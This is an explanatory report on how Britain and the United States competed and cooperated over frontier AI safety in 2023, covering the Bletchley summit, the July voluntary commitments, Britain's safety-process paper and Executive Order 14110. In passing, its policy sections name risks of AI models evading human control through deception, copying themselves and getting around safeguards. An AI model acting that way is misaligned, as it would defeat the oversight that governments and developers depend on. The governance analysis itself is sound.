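# United States–United Kingdom competition to lead frontier AI safety in late 2023

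## Britain, the United States and AI safety in 2023

In the second half of 2023 the British government tried to make the United Kingdom the centre of international work on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited governments, companies and researchers to a summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the estate north of London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Over the same months President Joe Biden's administration was writing its own AI policy. It obtained safety promises from leading American companies in July, and Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit opened. On the summit's first day Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech about AI in London, away from the conference. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American AI safety institute the same day, six days after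 Sunak announced a British one.

In Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, complained that the Americans had "definitely cut across the summit". But officials from both governments told Bloomberg that they had worked together closely.

### Frontier AI and the two kinds of risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 these were chiefly large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which can write, program and answer questions because their developers trained them on enormous amounts of text. The UK government's official introduction to its summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models". This definition has no fixed threshold, so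 the frontier moves whenever someone releases a better model. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the term for this reason. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes him calling "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that lets companies' existing products escape regulation.

Arguments about AI safety in 2023 were mostly about which harms to address first. Present-day harms are those AI already causes, such as biased algorithmic decisions about people, fake sexual images of real women, and disinformation. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, for instance if a terrorist used a model to help build a biological weapon, or if people lost control of a very capable system. The categories overlap somewhat, since disinformation can harm one person or affect an election,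 but the camps that prioritised each had different evidence and different constituencies. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) summarised the case made by sceptics of catastrophic risk, who argued that nobody had shown how the disasters would come about and that the warnings drew attention away from jobs and discrimination. Their opponents replied that governments should prepare for unlikely disasters if they are bad enough, and Covid was a recent example.

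British officials acknowledged in their introduction to the summit that AI safety had no "universally agreed definition". Their working definition was the prevention and mitigation of physical, psychological or economic harms from AI, which was broad enough to include every present-day harm on the list. The summit's agenda was much narrower than that definition, which left room for another government to propose a different choice of which risks count as AI safety and which come first.

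### How Britain came to host a summit

Britain had a marginal role in international discussions of AI rules in early 2023. Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* (2023) noted that Britain, having left the European Union, had no seat when American and EU officials met in Sweden in May to discuss AI rules. Fox News relayed a Politico report from March that the Biden administration had quietly rebuffed repeated British requests for more dialogue about AI standards. The two governments probably had not stopped discussing the subject entirely, since the International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, lists collaboration on AI technical standards among the aims of a regular US–UK technology dialogue. Still, the reported rebuffs help explain why Sunak had so much to ask for when he went to Washington in June.

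Sunak had three proposals, according to the Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden*. The first was an international AI summit, which Britain would host that autumn. The second was a global AI watchdog, which he hoped to see in London, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear programmes. The third was an international research body under the auspices of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

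Sunak announced the first of these on 7 June, the day before he met Biden. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited a warning from dozens of experts the week before that AI could endanger humanity on the scale of pandemics or nuclear weapons. It also described Brexit as an advantage that allowed Britain to act faster.

Biden supported Sunak's plan for an AI safety summit. In the joint text of 8 June, published by the UK government as *The Atlantic Declaration*, the United States welcomed the plan and promised "to attend at a high level". Biden went further at that day's press conference, saying "we're looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall", but later in the same answer he spoke of looking to Britain to "help lead" it (*The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, 2023). Ten days later, the UK government's *Tech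 entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* used the stronger version, citing Biden for the claim that Britain was well placed to lead the international effort.

The declaration's passage on AI mentions neither the watchdog nor the research body. Its last sentence, which attracted little notice, states that the United States "is undertaking a process to advance a comprehensive approach" to AI risk and opportunity, in consultation with companies, civil society and allies. The sentence gives no dates and does not mention an executive order, but the text British officials agreed to in June made clear that Washington was preparing its own policy.

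### The taskforce and the companies' promise

Sunak also had a team to support the summit, although he had set it up for a somewhat different job. On 24 April his government had announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce (*Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*). A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses, and most frontier models are foundation models. The taskforce was meant to work as fast as Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce. Its brief included safety from the start, but also "sovereign" national capability, wider use of AI across the economy and pilot projects in public services.

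Seven weeks later, on 12 June, Sunak used the *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) to present the same £100 million as proof that Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". The money had not originally been for safety alone, though the comparison may still have been fair. He also announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Everything else depended on this promise, because a government needs access to a model to evaluate it, which means systematically testing what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

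Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair on 18 June. On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to reflect its role in judging risks to public safety and global security. According to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), twelve weeks after Hogarth's appointment Yarin Gal of Oxford was research director, and the advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The taskforce's brief still included public services, but they now came last.

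### A narrow agenda

Like the taskforce, the summit focused on frontier AI. British officials chose to cover misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where an advanced system no longer acts in line with human values and intentions. They wrote that misinformation, bias and mass automation were also serious, but that existing international processes and domestic policy could best deal with them. Attendance would be limited to around 100 people.

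Britain had a decent argument for a summit on frontier models. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives the British reasoning that the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI already had AI programmes, but these either dealt mainly with other questions or brought together advanced economies. A meeting on frontier models that included China, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia would therefore not duplicate them. The organisers also did not entirely exclude societal harms, which delegates discussed as one of four groups of risks.

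Civil society groups were unpersuaded, and many thought that large companies had captured the term "AI safety". Most of the groups in London for the summit were not invited and met at the British Library instead, which reinforced their doubts. Sending present-day harms to other forums also hurt Britain diplomatically, because these were the risks that ordinary voters knew best, and Britain left Harris to address them in her London speech.

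### What each side had

The United States had a much larger AI industry than Britain. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) put private AI investment in 2022 at $47.4 billion in the United States, $13.4 billion in China and $4.4 billion in Britain. The British figure, which Bloomberg also reported, was less than a tenth of the American one. The gap grew in 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* (2024) put American investment that year at $67.2 billion, 17.8 times the British total, which implies about $3.8 billion for Britain. American developers also produced 61 notable models in 2023, far more than those of any other country. The 2022 figures count investment in startups but not what Google or Microsoft spent on their own research, so they probably understate the American lead.

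DeepMind, Britain's best asset, has its headquarters in London but is owned by Google, an American company. OpenAI and Anthropic, the other two companies in Sunak's access deal, are based in San Francisco. The US government could in principle order these companies to report on their models, while the British government was relying on their goodwill. Britain's AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said during the summit that the government planned no AI bill for the coming session of Parliament.

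Britain had a head start in building a government team to test frontier models, and it could bring people together. In June the head start still consisted only of a budget, a promise from three companies and an unfilled post of chair. Britain's ability to convene may have mattered more. Chatham House thought any "London effect" on AI governance would depend at first on convening and on setting an example, with Britain as a broker between the United States, China, the EU and the big technology companies. A gathering that included Chinese officials would probably have been harder to hold in Washington.

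Both leaders also had domestic motives. Sunak was behind in the polls, with an election due by January 2025. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Matthew Gill (2023) suggested that leading the world on AI might be Sunak's best chance of a legacy, and perhaps a welcome distraction from other problems. Gill also thought Sunak was sincere, because the summit was unlikely to win votes. Brexit was another motive. At the White House, Sunak mentioned without being asked that some people wondered what kind of partner Britain would be outside the EU.

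Biden's concerns were more domestic. In an interview that Fortune (2023) published on the day Biden signed the order, his deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed said the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone", and had seen fake images of himself and his dog and heard software copy a voice from three seconds of audio. Biden wanted labels on AI-generated content, and he worried that fraudsters could phone older Americans in a familiar voice. He also raised larger fears, telling Air Force Academy graduates a week before Sunak's visit that AI could "overtake human thinking". The Senate also planned to discuss how to maintain American leadership in AI at one of three briefings that summer.

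### The sequence of events

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 June | Sunak announces that Britain will host a global summit on AI safety. |
| 8 June | Biden backs the summit in Washington, and the two governments issue the Atlantic Declaration. |
| 12 June | Sunak announces the three companies' promise of early or priority access. |
| 18 June | The British government names Hogarth as chair of its taskforce. |
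| 21 July | The White House announces voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. |
| 24 August | The British government announces the summit's venue and dates. |
| 4 September | Britain publishes five objectives for the summit and opens formal talks with other countries and companies. |
| 7 September | The taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce. |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the UK AI Safety Institute. Harris confirms that she will attend the summit. |
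| 30 October | Biden signs Executive Order 14110. |
| 1 November | The summit opens and the countries present issue the Bletchley Declaration. Raimondo announces the US AI Safety Institute. Harris speaks in London. |
| 2 November | The summit closes. |

The voluntary commitments came in July, more than three months before the summit, and the executive order came two days before it. The July commitments are weaker evidence of an American attempt to act first, because Britain had not yet published the summit's dates or objectives. There is more reason to suspect such an attempt in the last week of October. In June the United States had promised high-level attendance, but Britain got confirmation that Harris would come only six days before the summit opened.

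### Telling competition from coordination

President Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before Britain's AI Safety Summit, but the timing alone is poor evidence of his motive. He may have wanted to upstage Britain, or he may have wanted Vice President Harris to have a new policy to present there.

Better evidence of competition would be British officials learning of an American step too late to adjust to it. Rival claims to be first, or to lead, are also some evidence, though politicians make such claims easily and often for voters at home. The strongest evidence would be one side losing something it had sought. Sunak made this fairly easy to test by telling London Tech Week that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, a role that only one country could fill.

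Prior notice of one government's plans is some evidence of coordination. Consultation is stronger evidence because it gives the ally a chance to change the plans' content or timing. Compatible texts would also count, if a company could satisfy both governments at once. Shared work, such as joint tests of a model, should count most because it requires staff and money and is hard to fake.

Officials' statements to reporters at the time deserve less weight. Asked whether Washington had upstaged him, Sunak told a Politico podcast that he was "really pleased" the Americans had chosen that moment (quoted in Tech Oversight Project, 2024). He may have been, but a host who felt upstaged by his most important guest would have had good reason to give the same answer.

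These events are consistent with both cooperation and competition. A government can warn its ally months ahead about an announcement that will still draw press coverage away from the ally. Raimondo told the summit that countries must find global solutions together, but also that "we will compete as nations". Sunak's June visit had already involved both. He came home with a joint text and the president's public backing for his summit, but without the watchdog he had hoped to bring to London.

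## The White House voluntary commitments of July 2023

The Biden administration was already negotiating with American AI companies when Sunak visited Washington in June. On 4 May Vice President Harris and senior officials had met the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Microsoft (Satya Nadella) and Google (Sundar Pichai). Biden dropped by to tell them they had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. According to the White House (2023) readout, he and Harris raised "both the current and potential risks" of AI, including those to national security, civil rights, privacy and jobs.

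According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, the White House told the companies to come back in a month with ideas for rules to govern their industry, and Reed's office then worked with them on a document setting out what they might accept. Biden announced the resulting commitments on 21 July, eleven weeks after the meeting. The seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

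Britain announced its summit nearly five weeks after the May meeting, so the American pledges cannot have started as a response to it. The White House may have sped them up afterwards, but Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, gave a domestic reason for haste. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) quotes him comparing AI with social media, whose harms government had failed to anticipate, and concluding that "we've got to move fast".

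To move fast, the White House negotiated in private with the companies that the rules were for. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, notes that officials and executives did this without public deliberation or authority from Congress. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, made a similar complaint at the time, saying in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) that technology executives should be part of the conversation but "should not be leading" it. The White House was also holding listening sessions with civil rights and union leaders, although the profile of Reed mentions only the companies as partners in the drafting.

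Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and the London company Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024.

### The eight commitments

The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments under three headings: safety, security and trust.

Under safety, the companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts red-team their systems, which means making structured attempts to get a system to fail or do harm. Testers should check for bias and discrimination, whether a model makes it easier to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, whether it can find and exploit software flaws, what it can do when connected to other tools or to physical systems, and whether it can copy itself. The second safety commitment was to share information with other companies and with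 governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

The security commitments begin with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model, so the companies promised to give access only to staff who need it and to set up programmes to detect insider threats. They also promised to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report flaws in their systems.

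Four commitments come under trust. Companies would develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images, though not for text. They would publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, including effects on fairness and bias. They would prioritize research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They would also build AI to help with problems like cancer and climate change.

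The first three commitments mainly concerned catastrophic risk. They covered weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models, which are close to the risks Britain later put at the centre of its summit, and the theft of model weights, which could let a thief run a model without the developer's safeguards. Watermarking and the research on societal risks dealt with present-day harms, chiefly deception and discrimination. Public reporting and the bounties could help with both kinds of risk. The eighth commitment did not concern risk.

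The American text therefore covered both kinds of risk six weeks before Britain published its objectives for the summit, and more than three months before Harris spoke in London. This timing makes it hard to argue that Washington invented a broad definition of AI safety to upstage Sunak. Reed was also concerned about both kinds, telling his profiler that "my job is to lose sleep over both". Including both was easy, though, because nobody had to rank the promises in the list.

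The commitments also mostly did not cover the products people were using in July 2023, because the ones that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than those already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Analysts at CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed this out within days. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signing company's own best model, presumably because the July wording would have covered little or nothing that a company like Adobe or Salesforce was building.

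### What Washington told its allies

According to the White House's July fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration had already consulted 20 governments about the commitments, including those of Britain, France, Japan, India, Kenya and Chile. It wanted the commitments to "support and complement" Britain's summit, India's chairmanship of the Global Partnership on AI, and the Hiroshima Process, in which Japan was leading G7 talks on common principles for AI. The White House's September fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), repeats the list of governments and mentions the summit again.

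This is evidence of coordination, though fairly weak evidence. British officials knew about the commitments before the public did, and the White House endorsed a summit that did not yet have a published date or venue. But the fact sheet gives no dates for the consultations and no example of a change an ally requested, so they may have amounted to little more than advance notice. Britain also had no special place among the 20 countries consulted. The White House called the Japanese process "a critical forum" for developing shared principles, while it credited Britain only with hosting a meeting. It also had its own plans for an international code of conduct, which it meant to work out with allies.

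All seven companies that signed in July were American, and they included every company in Sunak's access deal. When British officials asked frontier developers what they would promise, the developers already had a list they had negotiated with the White House. Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* predicted in July that the American pledges would probably "feature prominently" in the G7's discussions and at the British summit.

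The commitments were probably not a hostile move against Britain. American companies naturally negotiate with their own government, and the talks had begun before there was a summit to pre-empt. Britain also still had the three companies' June promise of access to their models, whereas the July commitments do not include a promise to let any government test a model.

### What Britain took over and what it added

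In September, Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. Six did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same day, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which describes nine processes that a good policy might include, and stressed that none was compulsory. The UK government page that collects the companies' policies also lists Inflection, so Britain had policies from the same seven companies that had signed the White House commitments.

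The paper states that many leading companies had committed to six of the nine processes "in July 2023", but its summary does not mention to whom.

| White House, July 2023 | Britain, October 2023 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Model evaluations and red teaming | Britain wanted tests throughout a model's life; the American text dealt with major releases. |
| Information sharing, and public reporting | Model reporting and information sharing | Britain merged two commitments into one process. |
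| Protection of model weights | Security controls including securing model weights | Britain added the surrounding infrastructure and supply chains. |
| Outside reporting of flaws | Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Very little. |
| Marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images | Identifiers of AI-generated material | Britain also suggested databases of AI output. |
| Research on societal risks | Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | Britain moved the emphasis from bias and privacy to frontier AI. |
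| AI for society's greatest challenges | None | Britain left it out. |
| None | Responsible capability scaling | New. |
| None | Preventing and monitoring model misuse | New. |
| None | Data input controls and audits | New. |

The two governments' priorities differ most clearly on research. The American commitment was about "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy". The British version starts with the emerging risks of frontier AI and mentions social impacts last. Britain still covered present-day harms by keeping the process on identifying AI-generated content, but it gave them less room.

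Britain's most important addition was responsible capability scaling, in which a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept and which safeguards it will need as its models become more dangerous. The company also prepares to pause development or release if those safeguards are not ready. The eight American commitments included nothing comparable. A company could run every test on the July list, find alarming results, publish them and release the model anyway without clearly breaking any commitment. Britain took the idea largely from industry and researchers, and Anthropic had already published such a policy.

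The other two additions, controls on input data and monitoring for misuse, extend a developer's responsibility for a model to the periods before training and after release. Before training, a company can remove data likely to give the model dangerous abilities. After release, it watches for harmful use and prepares for the worst cases.

OpenAI (2023) arranged its reply to the British government roughly under the British headings, but much of it is a progress report on the July commitments. For instance, the company described how it had tested its image generator DALL-E 3 for weapons risks "within the scope of our voluntary commitments", and how it had since started a working group on disclosing dangerous capabilities to other developers. This overlap is decent evidence that the two governments' requests were compatible, and it also suggests that the United States had set the terms.

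There was some competition for credit. British officials called their paper "the world's first overview of emerging safety processes focused on frontier AI". That is probably true if one reads "focused on frontier AI" strictly. The Independent linked the exercise to the government's wish to make Britain a world leader in the field.

The British paper asked for more than the companies had already given. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, scored the six companies' policies against the paper's 42 detailed practices. Their group of 15 researchers gave two points for a practice that a company met, one for a "maybe" and none for a failure. Anthropic got 82% of the possible points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost points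 mainly on capability scaling, and Anthropic mainly on data controls, both areas that Britain had added. The scores come from a quick reading of published policies and cannot show what the companies did.

Capability scaling policies later became common. Sixteen companies agreed to publish them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that have done so. Britain can claim some credit for spreading the idea, though less for what the policies contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria and gave them low scores. It found many of the commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

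### Were the pledges toothless?

Critics immediately pointed out that nobody could enforce the July commitments. The Associated Press's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023) noted that the text did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. It quoted James Steyer, head of the non-profit Common Sense Media, which Reed had once advised, as saying that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, called for enforceable rules from Congress and federal regulators in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). WilmerHale's lawyers found that the commitments also lacked a common set of tests, a precise standard for watermarks and a schedule for the public reports.

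In reply, officials told Reed's profiler that the pledges were what was possible in a month. They also presented them as temporary. The July text calls them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Zients said the government would use "every lever" to enforce the commitments but conceded that it needed legislation.

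The first reply is fair for July but weaker for September, because the White House had seven more weeks by then. In September it signed up eight more companies to the same eight commitments. It changed the scope of the commitments but did not require anyone to report on progress.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what the companies did afterwards. The researchers used the wording of the eight commitments to create 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for proof in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the remaining cases.

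The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. This seems likely, since the White House had worked out the text with companies of that kind.

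Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%. That average is high partly because half of them made no audio or image models, but the eight that did still averaged 84%. They did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero. (The paper's results section also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is inconsistent with the companies' individual scores.) The low figure probably overstates the neglect, because some of the eleven hardly develop models and any company has good reasons to keep quiet about its security. The results on testing are harder to excuse, since only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had red-teamed for every kind of risk on the July list. They were also the only two that demonstrably shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which did not exist when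 they signed the July commitments.

A high score does not prove that the pledges changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they have commercial reasons to do that anyway. A company could also score low without behaving badly, because the companies promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. Wang and colleagues blame the White House's design, which included no way to monitor the pledges. They suggest that the White House could have asked each company for a public report after six months.

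*How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a smaller, direct test of companies' behaviour. In February 2024, the writer sent test reports to AI companies to see whether their systems for receiving vulnerability reports worked. Google and Nvidia got perfect scores. Most others did so badly that a company could have reached the top five just by listing an email address and answering its messages.

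OpenAI's Superalignment team also shows how little a voluntary promise can bind a company. In its October 2023 reply to the British government, OpenAI cited the new team, which was to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and its plan to give that work a fifth of the computing power it had secured. It dissolved the team in mid-2024. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes that this triggered no accountability mechanism, because no forum existed in which a company had to justify such a decision. The paper rates voluntary commitments as a group, including those made in Seoul and the companies' own policies, as failing on four of six dimensions of governance and strained on the other two.

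The critics were therefore mostly right about enforcement, although the pledges did give outsiders something to measure companies against. The pledges also outlasted the rules that were supposed to follow them. President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the July commitments. In June 2026 he signed his own order, which Fortune (2026) reports will let the government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, although participation is voluntary.

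## Executive Order 14110, signed two days before the summit

On Monday 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made compulsory some of what AI companies had promised in July. A president can use an executive order to tell federal departments how to use their existing powers, but only Congress can create new law, so most of the 36-page order consists of tasks and deadlines for officials. The duties on companies that build the most capable models take up only part of section 4.2.

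### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 applied to dual-use foundation models. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines such a model as one that is trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision (learning from raw data that people haven't labelled), has at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights, and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

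The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. These closely resemble the risks Britain had chosen for its summit. A model still counts if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from exploiting its dangerous abilities, presumably because users sometimes get around them.

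To make companies report on these models, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents wide powers over private industry for the sake of national defence. In his speech at the signing, Biden (2023), in *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, compared this with mobilising the country for war or developing Covid vaccines. Here he was using the law to collect information. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require developers to tell the government about:

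- any training of such models, current or planned, and how the company protects that training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how the company protects them;
- how the models performed in red-team tests, and what the company has done to make them safer.

Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

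The order required NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, to write guidelines for the red-team tests within 270 days. They were due on 26 July 2024, about six months after companies were to start reporting. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

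All four subjects come from the list of tests that companies had agreed to in July. That list also included bias and discrimination, which the order left out of these interim reports. The order did not require NIST to add bias back, though NIST could have done so because the order's general definition of red-teaming covers "harmful or discriminatory outputs".

By the same deadline, NIST was also to extend its guide to AI risk management to cover generative AI, write guidance on developing generative models securely, and start work on benchmarks for auditing dangerous abilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Energy had 270 days to plan its own tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The order does not name the American AI safety institute that the commerce secretary announced two days later, although the institute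 took on much of this work.

### Reporting without approval

The order required developers to report on their models but not to get approval before releasing them. Section 4.2 set no licence requirement, waiting period or minimum safety standard. As under the July commitments, a company could report alarming test results and still release the model. Britain's paper, published three days earlier, had addressed this gap with a voluntary practice called responsible capability scaling, but the order included nothing similar.

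The order also probably did not require companies to run any tests, at least at first. The interim rule covered the results of testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had not tested for self-replication would have had no results to report.

Biden described the order as much stronger than it was. He said companies would have to "prove" their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them, and to share "rigorous independent test results". Section 4.2 requires neither proof of safety nor independent testers. The White House fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described the reporting duty accurately but similarly overstated its effect, claiming it would ensure systems were safe "before companies make them public".

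Compulsory reports were still an advance on the July commitments. The government would learn of a large training run before it finished and would receive test results from every company above the threshold, including those that had never promised anything. A company that released a model after reporting a bad result would also leave a record of what it knew. Britain had no such requirement and relied on a promise from three companies, but that promise covered access to the models themselves, while the American order required only documents about them.

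### The computing thresholds

The definition of a dual-use foundation model is hard to apply in advance, since nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it. The order therefore used computing power as a temporary substitute. Until the Commerce Department worked out better technical conditions, it was to require reports on anything above these thresholds:

| What had to be reported | Threshold |
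|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| A computing cluster in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second |

An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The thresholds for models count the total number of steps in training, while the threshold for clusters measures speed, so dividing one by the other gives a time:

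10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds

A cluster exactly at the threshold would need about 11.6 days at full theoretical speed to train a model that its developer had to report. Real clusters are slower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of the theoretical speed, the same training would take about 29 days.

The cluster rule therefore gave the government early warning by requiring reports of every single-site cluster that could produce a reportable model in roughly a month. A developer with a cluster half that size would not have to report the cluster, but would still have to report the model after training it for two months.

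The threshold for biological models was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a specialised model could help someone design a pathogen after far less training than a chatbot needs. A computing cluster at the order's reporting threshold for clusters would perform that many operations in about 17 minutes at full speed, or 42 minutes at 40% of full speed.

One of the main objections to the order from the right was that many modest-sized and open-source companies would face government scrutiny they had not expected, as Brent Skorup of the Mercatus Center, a libertarian think tank, complained in Nover's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?* For general models this seems wrong, at least at the original threshold. Probably no model on the market in October 2023 had used 10²⁶ operations, and a modest-sized company could not have afforded that many. Skorup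 had a better case on biology, since a cluster a thousandth as large as the reportable kind could cross the lower threshold in a month. The order also directed the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly.

The computing power used to train a model is a rough measure of how dangerous it is. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less training, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the dangerous models each year. But developers can estimate the size of a training run before it starts, when they cannot yet estimate the model's abilities.

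The thresholds also mattered to Britain, because the order reached foreign developers who rented American computers. Under a separate law on economic emergencies, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The order's temporary test for such a model was again 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster of the reportable size. This part of the order made no exception for allies, so if a London company had trained a frontier model on Amazon's or Microsoft's machines, the rules would have required the provider to identify it to the US government. The British government had no similar legal power over models that Americans trained.

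### Civil rights, workers and consumers

Frontier models take up a fairly small part of the order. Separate sections cover competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and the government's own use of AI, and they are much more specific about present-day harms than the July commitments were.

On civil rights, the attorney general had a year to report on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, parole, bail, police surveillance and crime prediction. The health department had to publish a plan for using algorithms in public benefits, covering how to detect unjust denials and how people could appeal to a human reviewer. The housing department had 180 days to issue guidance on tenant-screening systems that might break fair housing law.

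The order required the Labor Department to write principles for employers on job losses, working conditions and the data they collect about their staff. The department also had to make clear that employers who monitor employees' work with AI must still pay them for all their hours. The president's economic advisers were to report on how AI would affect the labour market.

The provisions on consumers were weaker because many consumer protection agencies are independent of the president. The order "encouraged" them to use their powers against fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy, but could do little more. It also required the health department to set up a programme to collect reports of harm from AI in healthcare.

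Biden's allies had pushed for these sections. Boak and O'Brien report in *Biden signing new AI order* (2023) that labour and civil rights groups put significant pressure on the White House to address AI's existing harms. The American Civil Liberties Union was among the groups that met officials. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, told Nover that he was pleased with the order's accountability for the government's own use of AI, but disappointed that it did not ban "really harmful uses" in federal law enforcement.

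Many people at the time contrasted the order's breadth with Britain's narrow agenda. In the BBC's *US announces 'strongest global action yet' on AI safety*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus praised the order for covering both current and long-term risks with "some - though probably not enough - teeth", and said the summit had not focused enough on the present. A Washington Post story republished by ITPro Today described a split between Sunak's "doomsday scenarios" and the White House's "tangible problems".

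Most of the order's pages covered present-day harms and the ordinary business of government, but its new duties on developers were almost entirely about catastrophic risk. A company training a frontier model had to report on its security and on tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. It did not have to report whether the model discriminated against job applicants. On present-day harms like this, the order mostly directed officials to write reports and to issue guidance on how existing laws applied.

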